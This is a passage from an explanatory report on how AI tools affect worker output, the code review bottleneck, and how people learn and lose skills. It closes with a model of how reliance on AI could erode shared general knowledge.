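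That explanation is an inference, because neither experiment varied the form of the help. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and marks for a written reply are much easier to raise than a shop's profits. A university debating competition supports the explanation more directly, because all the debaters had the same tool. Agrawal and colleagues report that the tool made weaker debaters clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments. A better test would give one group finished drafts and another group advice on the same problem.

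Published experiments may exaggerate the equalising effect. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that over 70% of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Novices tended to gain more on those, but results on complex tasks were mixed. They also warn that some of the novices' gains may come from "passive pasting", where people submit the model's answer unchanged. Such gains measure how good the model is and show little about the person's own ability.

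### Whether AI can spread expertise

If AI helps less trained people most, it might let them do work that now belongs to professionals, as the labour economist David Autor argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). In his account, computers made information easy to get, which raised the value of people who make decisions with it, mostly graduates. Computers also automated many of the clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale. He argues that AI could reverse this by guiding people through decisions and preventing dangerous mistakes, so that more workers could take on some of the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers.

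Autor's argument is more conditional than its optimistic title suggests. Workers need foundational training and judgment to use AI well. A pneumatic nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time but may injure a hobbyist. Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", because people will decide how to use AI.

In the Argentine experiment, people with little higher education did well on an unfamiliar problem, which is a better result than his conditions would suggest. But the task needed no specialist knowledge, and a bad answer harmed nobody. The Kenyan results fit his warning about the nail gun better.

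Training is also not enough if the law or an employer forbids people to use it. A nurse with an excellent diagnostic model can do little with its diagnosis if she is not allowed to prescribe. Agrawal and colleagues similarly say that the full benefit of AI diagnosis may require giving more people authority to prescribe.

Autor's own account of why expertise pays raises a harder problem for his argument. In 2022 the median air traffic controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, though both prevent collisions. Controllers earn more because their expertise is necessary and scarce. If AI lets many more people do expert work, the expertise becomes less scarce and the pay for it may fall. Such a technology can lower wages in an occupation while increasing employment in it, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note. Patients and clients gain from cheaper services,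 but whether the new experts join the middle class depends on how much more of the service people buy when its price falls.

A tool that makes beginners more productive does them little good if employers use it instead of hiring them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior employees by 13%, while the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%.

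### More code than finished software

The best evidence on output comes from programming, where software records nearly everything people do. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

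The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to developers at the company whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Their main estimate for the level of use in April 2026 is a 46% increase.

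The size of that effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools, found average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, but neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as a best case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. AI increased output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

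The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The added work also included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Managers, who had previously written little code, had the largest gain, at 86%. The model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would predict this if managers know what needs doing but lack the time or practice to do it.

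Developers can open more pull requests without producing more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each AI user with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. It covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on a task independently and return the result. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

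| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this difference with a model in which each stage of development combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and planning. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and they estimate it at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be worth nothing without extra human effort.

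At 0.25, extra code helps only a little. Suppose that human effort at a stage stays the same and the amount of work reaching it is multiplied by A. The output of the stage is then multiplied by

[wA⁻³ + (1 − w)]^(−1/3)

where w, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the stage relies on the incoming work. If w is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the incoming work raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of incoming work raises it by 26%. Almost all the benefit comes from the first doubling, and after that the only way to get much more is to speed up the people or replace them.

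Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which explanation is right. The data also leave out most software that companies write for themselves, which could be improving.

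### The checking bottleneck

At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company automated much of the judgment involved in checking because work was piling up there, whereas the argument about better tools and automation would suggest leaving that judgment to humans and automating the rest.

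Other organisations show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI-related software projects, where human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines of code over the study period. Comments on work with no trace of AI fell until they were about as rare as comments on AI-assisted work. People may have been using AI without leaving a trace, or reviewers with too much to read may have become less careful about everything.

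This may have done no harm. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many human reviews had never caught much. But these measures include only faults that someone notices quickly, and a flaw in security or design can stay hidden for years. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and a count of undone changes wouldn't show whether that learning had been lost.

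In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems automation creates for human operators in industrial plants and flight decks. She argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Designers also ask people to watch the machine, though attention fades when nothing goes wrong for hours. Operators meanwhile get less practice at the job they must take over in an emergency. As automation improves, emergencies become rarer and the owner has to spend more on maintaining operators' skills. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* applies this argument to office work.

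Errors in AI-written text are harder to notice than most faults in a chemical plant. A failing pump may set off an alarm, but a wrong paragraph in the analyst's report reads as smoothly as a correct one, so she cannot tell from the writing which parts need checking.

Checking also seems to be tiring. Hendrick cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers, in which those who had to supervise AI closely reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload than those with less demanding uses. Workers who felt exhausted by AI reported making major errors 39% more often. A survey like this can't establish cause, since people in difficult jobs may both supervise more AI and make more mistakes. In the same survey, workers who used AI to get rid of repetitive chores reported less burnout.

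He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. This would at least make the trade-off between review and output deliberate, but it would also slow the output that companies bought the tools to increase.

### Tools that reward practice

If good judgment becomes the scarce resource, it matters whether using a tool helps people develop it. People can learn to use a calculator in minutes, and ten years of daily use adds little to their skill. A beginner can do almost nothing with a guitar in the first week, but a professional can still be improving after 20 years. The guitar also has a much richer practice around it than the calculator does, with shared standards of good playing, words for what is wrong with a performance, and traditions such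 as flamenco and classical that use different versions of the instrument.

Learning the guitar trains the ear as well as the fingers. A good player hears faults that a beginner misses and so always has something to work on, which is a form of opportunity judgment. Thin tools, such as calculators, don't provide this training, but they are no worse for it, since hardly anyone wants to spend years mastering a calculator. They become a problem when they replace a thick practice like playing the guitar, because people then lose the training along with the effort.

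Chat interfaces seem to do little to teach people how to use them well. Anyone can get something useful out of one on the first day, but an empty text box doesn't show them how to get more. The educated Argentines wrote more detailed prompts, which shows that some skill is involved. But the whole session lasted about 20 minutes, so they must have brought most of that skill with them.

The software company offers better evidence that practice with AI improves results. He and colleagues estimate that developers' output was 1.51 times its previous level three months after they started using AI, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. Growing mastery could explain the increase, but the models also improved over those months, and productive developers may simply use AI more, so the researchers treat the link between accumulated use and output as an association. These developers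 were also already practising a craft, programming, with its own standards of good work, so using AI may have become part of that thick practice without becoming a thick practice itself.

Other interfaces leave more room for mastery. ComfyUI, a program for generating images, lets users connect the steps of the process on a canvas, and they exchange techniques for controlling details such as a character's appearance, which is hard to keep consistent. Some enthusiasts have spent thousands of hours exploring how chat models behave and can describe differences between them that casual users never see. Unlike guitarists, both groups work with tools that developers replace every few months. Their ability to judge a picture or an argument should therefore outlast their skill at phrasing requests, which may soon be worthless.

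Some designers are trying to make ordinary AI tools require more thought from their users. *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes prototypes of "tools for thought". Besides helping to draft a report, such a tool might point out that two sources conflict, offer another reading of the data or ask a probing question. The junior analyst might learn that the company and its bank give different accounts of the company's debts, and have to decide which to believe before the draft continued.

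Sarkar and colleagues give no figures on whether people who use the prototypes produce better work or think better afterwards. A tool that always finds the conflict for the analyst might not make her any better at finding one herself. The questions also take time, which is hard to justify to an employer who counts reports or pull requests. Their survey suggests that people already check AI output more carefully when the stakes are high, so the prompts would make the most difference in routine work, where users have the least patience for them.

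## How skills are learned, kept and lost

A tool that questions the junior analyst might make her better at her job, but that depends on how people learn. When a model compiles a company's debts for her, that is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it is another example.

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and attention. They think the basic abilities are fairly safe. Exercises meant to train them mostly improve performance on the exercises themselves, and abilities that are so hard to improve may also be hard to damage. But schooling does seem to change these abilities slightly, so years of offloading might too, especially in early childhood.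 Skills are more fragile because people need practice to acquire and keep them.

### Why help can raise performance and lower learning

To value a shipping company by herself, the analyst has to decide what matters, remember how to treat its leased ships, and find out why her spreadsheet gives a negative price. If a model writes the valuation, she has a better report by lunchtime but does none of this work.

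People can put less effort into learning when they use AI. In an experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, people learned about a topic through either Google or an AI model, then wrote advice for a friend without using either. The AI users spent less time learning and learned less, and readers found their advice less helpful. Google users had to open several pages and combine what they found, while AI users received a finished summary.

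She also gets less practice at recalling things from memory. Recalling a rule makes it easier to recall the next time, so someone who never has to recall it tends to forget it. In an experiment with 54 essay writers, 83% of those using a language model could not accurately quote the essay they had just written. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats that result as suggestive at most, because it comes from a preprint of a small study and a published comment documents problems with the analysis.

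Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings. When an analyst corrects her own error, she finds out what she had misunderstood, but a correct draft from a model doesn't show her which errors she would have made.

Finally, she may misjudge her own skill, because a good report looks like evidence that its author can write good reports. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

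Much of the practice that people lose when they use AI was never formal training. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software developers, who said that with AI they read less documentation, discussed fewer problems with colleagues and less often stepped through code with a debugger to see what it did. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before, but a developer who fixes a bug by asking a model may learn much less than one who traces the cause herself.

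### When the tool gives the answer

The best-known experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface running on GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

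Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm, but its users had learned no more than pupils with a textbook, despite their higher practice scores.

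People can do worse after much less exposure than that. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 American adults from an online research platform. People in the AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After a series of practice problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

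| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that minimum by copying. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before the practice, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping also shrank, and could be due to chance.

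Part of the gap is missed practice, because the people without AI had just worked through 11 problems while many of the others had copied the answers. The rest may be unwillingness to try, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, and skipping a problem did not reduce their pay. Liu and colleagues suggest that a tool which answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort feels excessive and the tool is more tempting the next time. They tested people immediately, so the effect could have vanished by the next morning, or it could build up with daily use.

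How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. The few who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the tool, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

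Most of the people in those experiments already knew something about fractions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) instead gave programmers Trio, a code library they had never used. Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, says in its summary of the research that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow.

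In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who coded with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They saved so little time partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, the skill people would need to check a model's code. Those who worked by hand had run into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing them was good practice.

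Here too, results varied with how people used the tool. The four participants who left all the coding to the assistant were the fastest and scored 39%. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%, and took slightly less time than people without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are too small to support conclusions, but the differences justify a better experiment.

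A better experiment would assign the kind of help at random, as *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) did with 54 computer science students. They had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that explained the programming language and offered generic snippets of up to five lines, which they had to adapt. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

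The agent's users finished sooner and their games worked better, but they scored far lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Everyone then added features with help only from the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions had been equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. The agent's users also said they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Telling people about the trade-off may therefore do little to change how they use AI.

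### When the tool teaches

The same kind of model can also help people learn. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course. The researchers randomised the order in which undergraduates took two lessons, one with the tutor and one in a well-designed class that required active participation, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test straight afterwards, and needed less time.

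This is a strong result because the comparison was with good teaching. But it covers only one lesson with each method, at a very selective university, and students took the test immediately after the lesson. Harvard students are also more likely than most to work through a lesson just because they were given it.

Oreopoulos and Low tested a tutor on pupils with less reason to cooperate. For two years, they randomly assigned whole grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, a mathematics exercise website, during their daily remedial sessions. The website came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included exercise software without an AI tutor.

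Pupils in the assigned grades gained about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The estimate is 0.14 standard deviations for those who took part throughout the second year. The program cost roughly $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain is good value. But the gain was about what earlier research on Khan Academy would predict for the same hours of practice without AI.

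One reason is that pupils seldom used the tutor. Although 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or messages such as "idk". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils wrote to it no more than before.

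LA School Report describes a similar problem in a Stanford study of a different AI tutor. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected hour. Supervision can help, though. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) examines schools in India that protected time for Khan Academy and supervised its use. Weekly practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes, and mathematics results improved by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks.

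The experiments differ most clearly in whether the learner had to attempt the problem. In the two experiments that randomly assigned learners to different kinds of help, in Turkey and among the computer science students, learners did better with the tool that left them work to do. People who chose to ask for hints or explanations also did better than those who asked for answers. But withholding answers only prevents harm. For a tool to teach anything, the learner must also respond to it, and a good lesson or a supervising teacher seems better at getting that response than a chat window.

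An AI tool's effect on learning also depends on what the tool replaces. In Liu's fraction experiments, the people without AI practised hard and saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. That is a good way to learn, so a tool that gave them the answers was bound to compare badly. The same tool might do less harm to a pupil who would otherwise have given up. What the assistant replaced may also partly explain why participants in the Argentine experiment kept some of their gains after losing it. They had never done the task before, and the assistant's replies gave them a good example to imitate. Cash and colleagues cite early evidence that people's writing can improve when they treat AI output as a model to follow. But one short session cannot show whether people who had an assistant every day would keep learning from it.

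The junior analyst has no teacher or weekly quiz. She would probably learn more if she asked the model to criticise her own valuation instead of writing one for her. But her reports are due on Friday, and her employer judges her by them.

### Whether experts lose their skills

Experts have skills they could lose, but they also have knowledge that helps them check the tool. Nobody knows how much that knowledge protects them, and Cash and colleagues list the effect of a person's initial skill as an open question.

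The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at several clinics that introduced such a system (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a drop of about a fifth.

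Cash and colleagues note that, once the clinics had the system, its use in each procedure was decided at random. The later patients with and without AI are therefore comparable with each other, but not necessarily with the earlier patients. The claim about lost skill depends on comparing later patients with earlier ones.

Critics soon pointed this out, and Margondai and colleagues summarise their objections. The most damaging is that the patients in the before and after groups differed in characteristics that affect detection. A younger group would have fewer adenomas to find, so the detection rate would fall even if every doctor was as good as before. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. If the clinics had become busier, doctors may have rushed, which could explain the fall. Only 19 doctors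 took part, so a few could have moved the average.

Another objection is that two other measures, the number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. The study's small size weakens this objection, because a real decline can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a small sample. Still, a doctor who had become a fifth worse at finding adenomas should have found fewer on every measure.

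An earlier randomised trial, run under ordinary clinical conditions, found that this class of AI did not improve detection. Doctors could still become dependent on a tool that doesn't help them, because a doctor may look less carefully when she thinks the software is checking too.

Even if the fall in detection was real and the doctors caused it, they may not have lost any skill. They might have become used to marks on the screen and paid less attention when the marks were missing, and a week of working alone might have restored their attention. Researchers cannot distinguish inattention from lost skill using Budzyń and colleagues' comparison. They would have to remove the system permanently and see whether detection recovered.

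A comparison of this kind can show that detection fell in doctors' normal clinical work, but it is bad at showing why. A prospective trial, planned before the AI is introduced, can do better. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it on the same recorded procedures, so that differences between patients could not explain the result. But doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual, which would hide the lapse in attention that harms patients.

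Airline automation has a longer record. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on it found that pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. If offices are similar, the senior analyst will still be able to build a spreadsheet without the model, but she is more likely to lose the habit of asking whether the spreadsheet's assumptions make sense, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about automation.

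### Who becomes an expert

Experts who lose a skill can probably regain some of it with practice. Never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, is harder to fix because there is no old skill to revive. A researcher quoted in Scientific American (2026) expects that future programmers, accountants and lawyers may not understand the foundations of their work if they lack hands-on experience.

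In many professions, newcomers learn by doing the dull work. A junior lawyer reads hundreds of contracts and learns to recognize a strange clause. The firm puts up with her mistakes partly because somebody has to read the contracts. If a model reads them, the firm pays for her training without getting much useful work in return, and a rival may hire her once she is good. Each firm therefore has a reason to let the others do the training.

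Hiring fewer beginners takes years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession hires 100 beginners a year, who each spend five years learning and 25 years as experts, and nobody leaves early. It has 2,500 experts. If it halves its hiring, that number stays the same for five years. After that, 50 new experts replace every 100 who retire. The profession still has 2,250 experts ten years after the cut, which few people would call a crisis, but only 1,250 after 30 years.

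Suppose instead that the profession goes on hiring 100 beginners a year, but half of them never become competent because AI did the work that would have taught them. The number of real experts would fall in exactly the same way. But employment figures would not change, even if never-skilling affected every beginner, because all 2,500 people would still have the job title.

Managers may not notice either. Among the computer science students using the agent, novices produced code as accurate as more experienced students did, but understood it less. Among those using the chatbot, students who knew more produced better code. An employer who promotes people for the quality of their AI-assisted work could therefore promote someone who cannot tell when the model is wrong.

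Junior hiring fell at American companies that adopted AI but hardly changed in Denmark. The American fall doesn't show that AI took the work, because remote work could also explain it. Beginners learn a lot by overhearing colleagues and asking them small questions, which is harder when working from home, so a company whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. AI can also help with many of the jobs that can be done remotely, so the two explanations predict falls in many of the same occupations. To separate them, researchers could compare companies that use AI to a similar extent but differ in how much of their staff works from home.

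Professions may well adapt. Surgeons and pilots already train on simulators so that they don't learn entirely on patients and passengers. An AI tutor as good as the one at Harvard could take a junior lawyer through more unusual clauses in a month than she would see in a year of ordinary work. A firm could also ask beginners to write some drafts unaided and compare them with the model's. This training would take time that now goes to paying clients, so a firm gains by leaving it to others. A profession that licenses its members could remove that advantage by requiring every firm to provide the training.

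### Calculators, maps and writing

Similar worries about earlier tools were often wrong. Plato complained that writing would weaken memory, but few people now think that literacy made people less intelligent. Calculators are a better test, because researchers have studied them in detail. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at both calculation and problem-solving.

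Those reviews show that a tool can do part of the thinking without weakening the mind. They also fit the results from AI tutors. In a classroom, a teacher decides when pupils may use a calculator, and the pupils still have to work out whether to multiply or divide. A calculator that read the question and wrote out the whole solution would be closer to GPT Base. Margondai and colleagues similarly distinguish earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation, from generative AI, which can also compose the thought. They regard this distinction as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established.

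The evidence on other technologies is less consistent. People who habitually navigate by satellite have worse spatial memory and lose more of it over three years. Lost practice could explain this, but people with a poor sense of direction may also rely more on satellite navigation. A famous finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up has repeatedly failed to replicate. A review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults found less cognitive impairment among those who used more technology. But healthy people may find technology easier to use, and the review covers technology in general, so it cannot show whether a young analyst using AI will learn to value a company.

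Losing a skill to a machine sometimes does no harm. Hardly anyone misses long division, because calculators are cheap, nearly always available and almost never wrong. Calculators can handle fractions too, but Liu and colleagues point out that a pupil who does not understand fractions will struggle with algebra. The analyst's model is a riskier substitute for skill than a calculator in all these respects. Her firm rents it from a single supplier, and the work it does for her is the groundwork for harder judgments later. It also makes enough errors that she needs to check its output, which requires the skill she has been leaving to the model.

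## How individual reliance can reduce shared knowledge

When the junior analyst works something out for herself, other people benefit too. Suppose she spends three hours finding out why a shipping company's leases distort its profits, then leaves a note that saves each of her nine colleagues half an hour. With AI she could get the answer in one hour, but she would not understand it well enough to write the note. She would save two hours, but her colleagues would lose a total of four and a half.

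If all ten analysts use AI, each saves two hours on her own problem but loses four and a half hours of help from her colleagues' nine notes, a net loss of two and a half hours. But an analyst who stops using AI on her own loses those two hours and doesn't get anyone else's notes back. Economists call the benefit of her notes to her colleagues an externality, an effect on others that the person choosing has no incentive to consider. The problem disappears if AI can also supply what the notes contained, and much of the debate is about whether it can.

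### How general knowledge could collapse

The best-known analysis of this problem is a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from context-specific knowledge about a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. General knowledge is useful to many people, who maintain it through their shared contributions. In the model, each kind of knowledge makes the other more valuable, and context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

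In each period, a new group of people decides how much effort to put into learning. A person's effort teaches her about her own case and adds a little to the general knowledge that the next group inherits. She ignores that addition when she decides because it is too small to affect her. Her reason for making the effort is to learn about her own case, and AI gives her advice about that. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge.

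She chooses the effort e at which a little more would cost as much as it gained her:

e^(α − 1) = c × G(X) × g(s + λe + τ)

X is the stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the probability that she gets the general part of the problem right. The sum in the last bracket is everything she knows about her own case, which comes from what she already knew (s), her effort (λe) and the AI's advice, whose accuracy is τ. g is the benefit of knowing slightly more about the case, which shrinks as she learns more. α determines how quickly effort becomes burdensome, and c combines the remaining constants. She therefore puts in more effort when there is more general knowledge, and less when the AI is more accurate.

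The next group's stock of general knowledge follows from

1/X(next) = 1/(X + kE) + d

where E is the total effort of everyone who shares what they learn, and k is how much of it becomes general knowledge. The constant d represents change in the world. New diseases and new financial products appear, so old knowledge goes out of date, and if nobody makes an effort, X shrinks towards zero.

Whether knowledge can collapse completely at a finite level of AI accuracy depends on how strongly people's effort responds to changes in its reward. This elasticity of effort equals 1/(α − 1), and its critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

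The number comes from what happens when general knowledge is already scarce. Halving that knowledge then cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter of its previous level. It also lowers the reward for effort by about 30%. With an elasticity of 4, people respond by cutting their effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, only half of what is needed, so knowledge keeps falling.

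Above 4, a community settles at a high level of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, and ends up with none if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level. Just before the two meet, better AI leaves people knowing less about their own cases, because they cut their own learning by more than the AI adds. Once AI is accurate enough for the two to meet, the high level no longer exists and every community eventually loses all its general knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. The AI's advice is still accurate, but it is useless because nobody understands enough to apply it.

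When the response is below 4, there is no tipping point, so a community's knowledge does not collapse suddenly. It settles at a single positive level, which falls gradually as AI improves and approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

Long-run welfare can peak well before AI reaches its maximum accuracy. Better advice improves each decision, but by less and less once the advice is already good. Meanwhile, each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it remains. The best accuracy is where these two effects balance, and for some values of the model's constants the best accuracy is zero. The current group can only gain from the extra information that better AI provides, but the loss of general knowledge harms later groups.

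### A simplified example

This example is not from Acemoglu and colleagues and is much simpler than the model. Let K be general knowledge and a the accuracy of AI, from 0 to 1. People's effort is e = K(1 − a), so they try harder when there is more knowledge to build on and less when AI is more accurate. Each period, a fifth of knowledge goes out of date and each unit of effort adds 0.4 units, so next period's knowledge is 0.8K + 0.4e. Substituting for e gives K(1.2 − 0.4a). Knowledge grows by 10% a period when a is 0.25, stays constant when a is 0.5, and shrinks by 10% when a is 0.75.

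Suppose also that the value of people's decisions is K(0.6 + 0.4a), so better AI improves decisions at any given level of knowledge.

| Period | Knowledge, a = 0.25 | Value of decisions, a = 0.25 | Knowledge, a = 0.75 | Value of decisions, a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 110 | 77 | 90 | 81 |
| 2 | 121 | 85 | 81 | 73 |
| 5 | 161 | 113 | 59 | 53 |
| 10 | 259 | 182 | 35 | 31 |

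A trial that ended after period 1 would favour the more accurate AI, even though it leads to worse decisions in every later period. Unlike the full model, the example has no upper limit on knowledge and no tipping point that depends on where a community starts.

### Which assumptions matter

If effort in the example fell only half as much in response to AI, next period's knowledge would be K(1.2 − 0.2a), which never shrinks, even with perfect AI. The result is the same if half the people ignore AI. The pessimistic result therefore depends on assuming that people are identical and all respond strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that effort may respond weakly in medicine, where doctors must complete years of training. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that liability, reputation and enjoyment of the work keep lawyers and engineers learning too.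 They expect the response to vary widely between fields, and point out that the original paper does not measure it. Required training may protect less than it seems to, because people can spend the required hours using AI and learn little, as the Turkish pupils with GPT Base did.

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already false in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption themselves by adding a steady flow of knowledge from AI, which they consider realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. If AI adds 5 units of knowledge each period in the simplified example, knowledge falls from 100 and settles at 50 when a is 0.75,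 or at 25 when a is 1.

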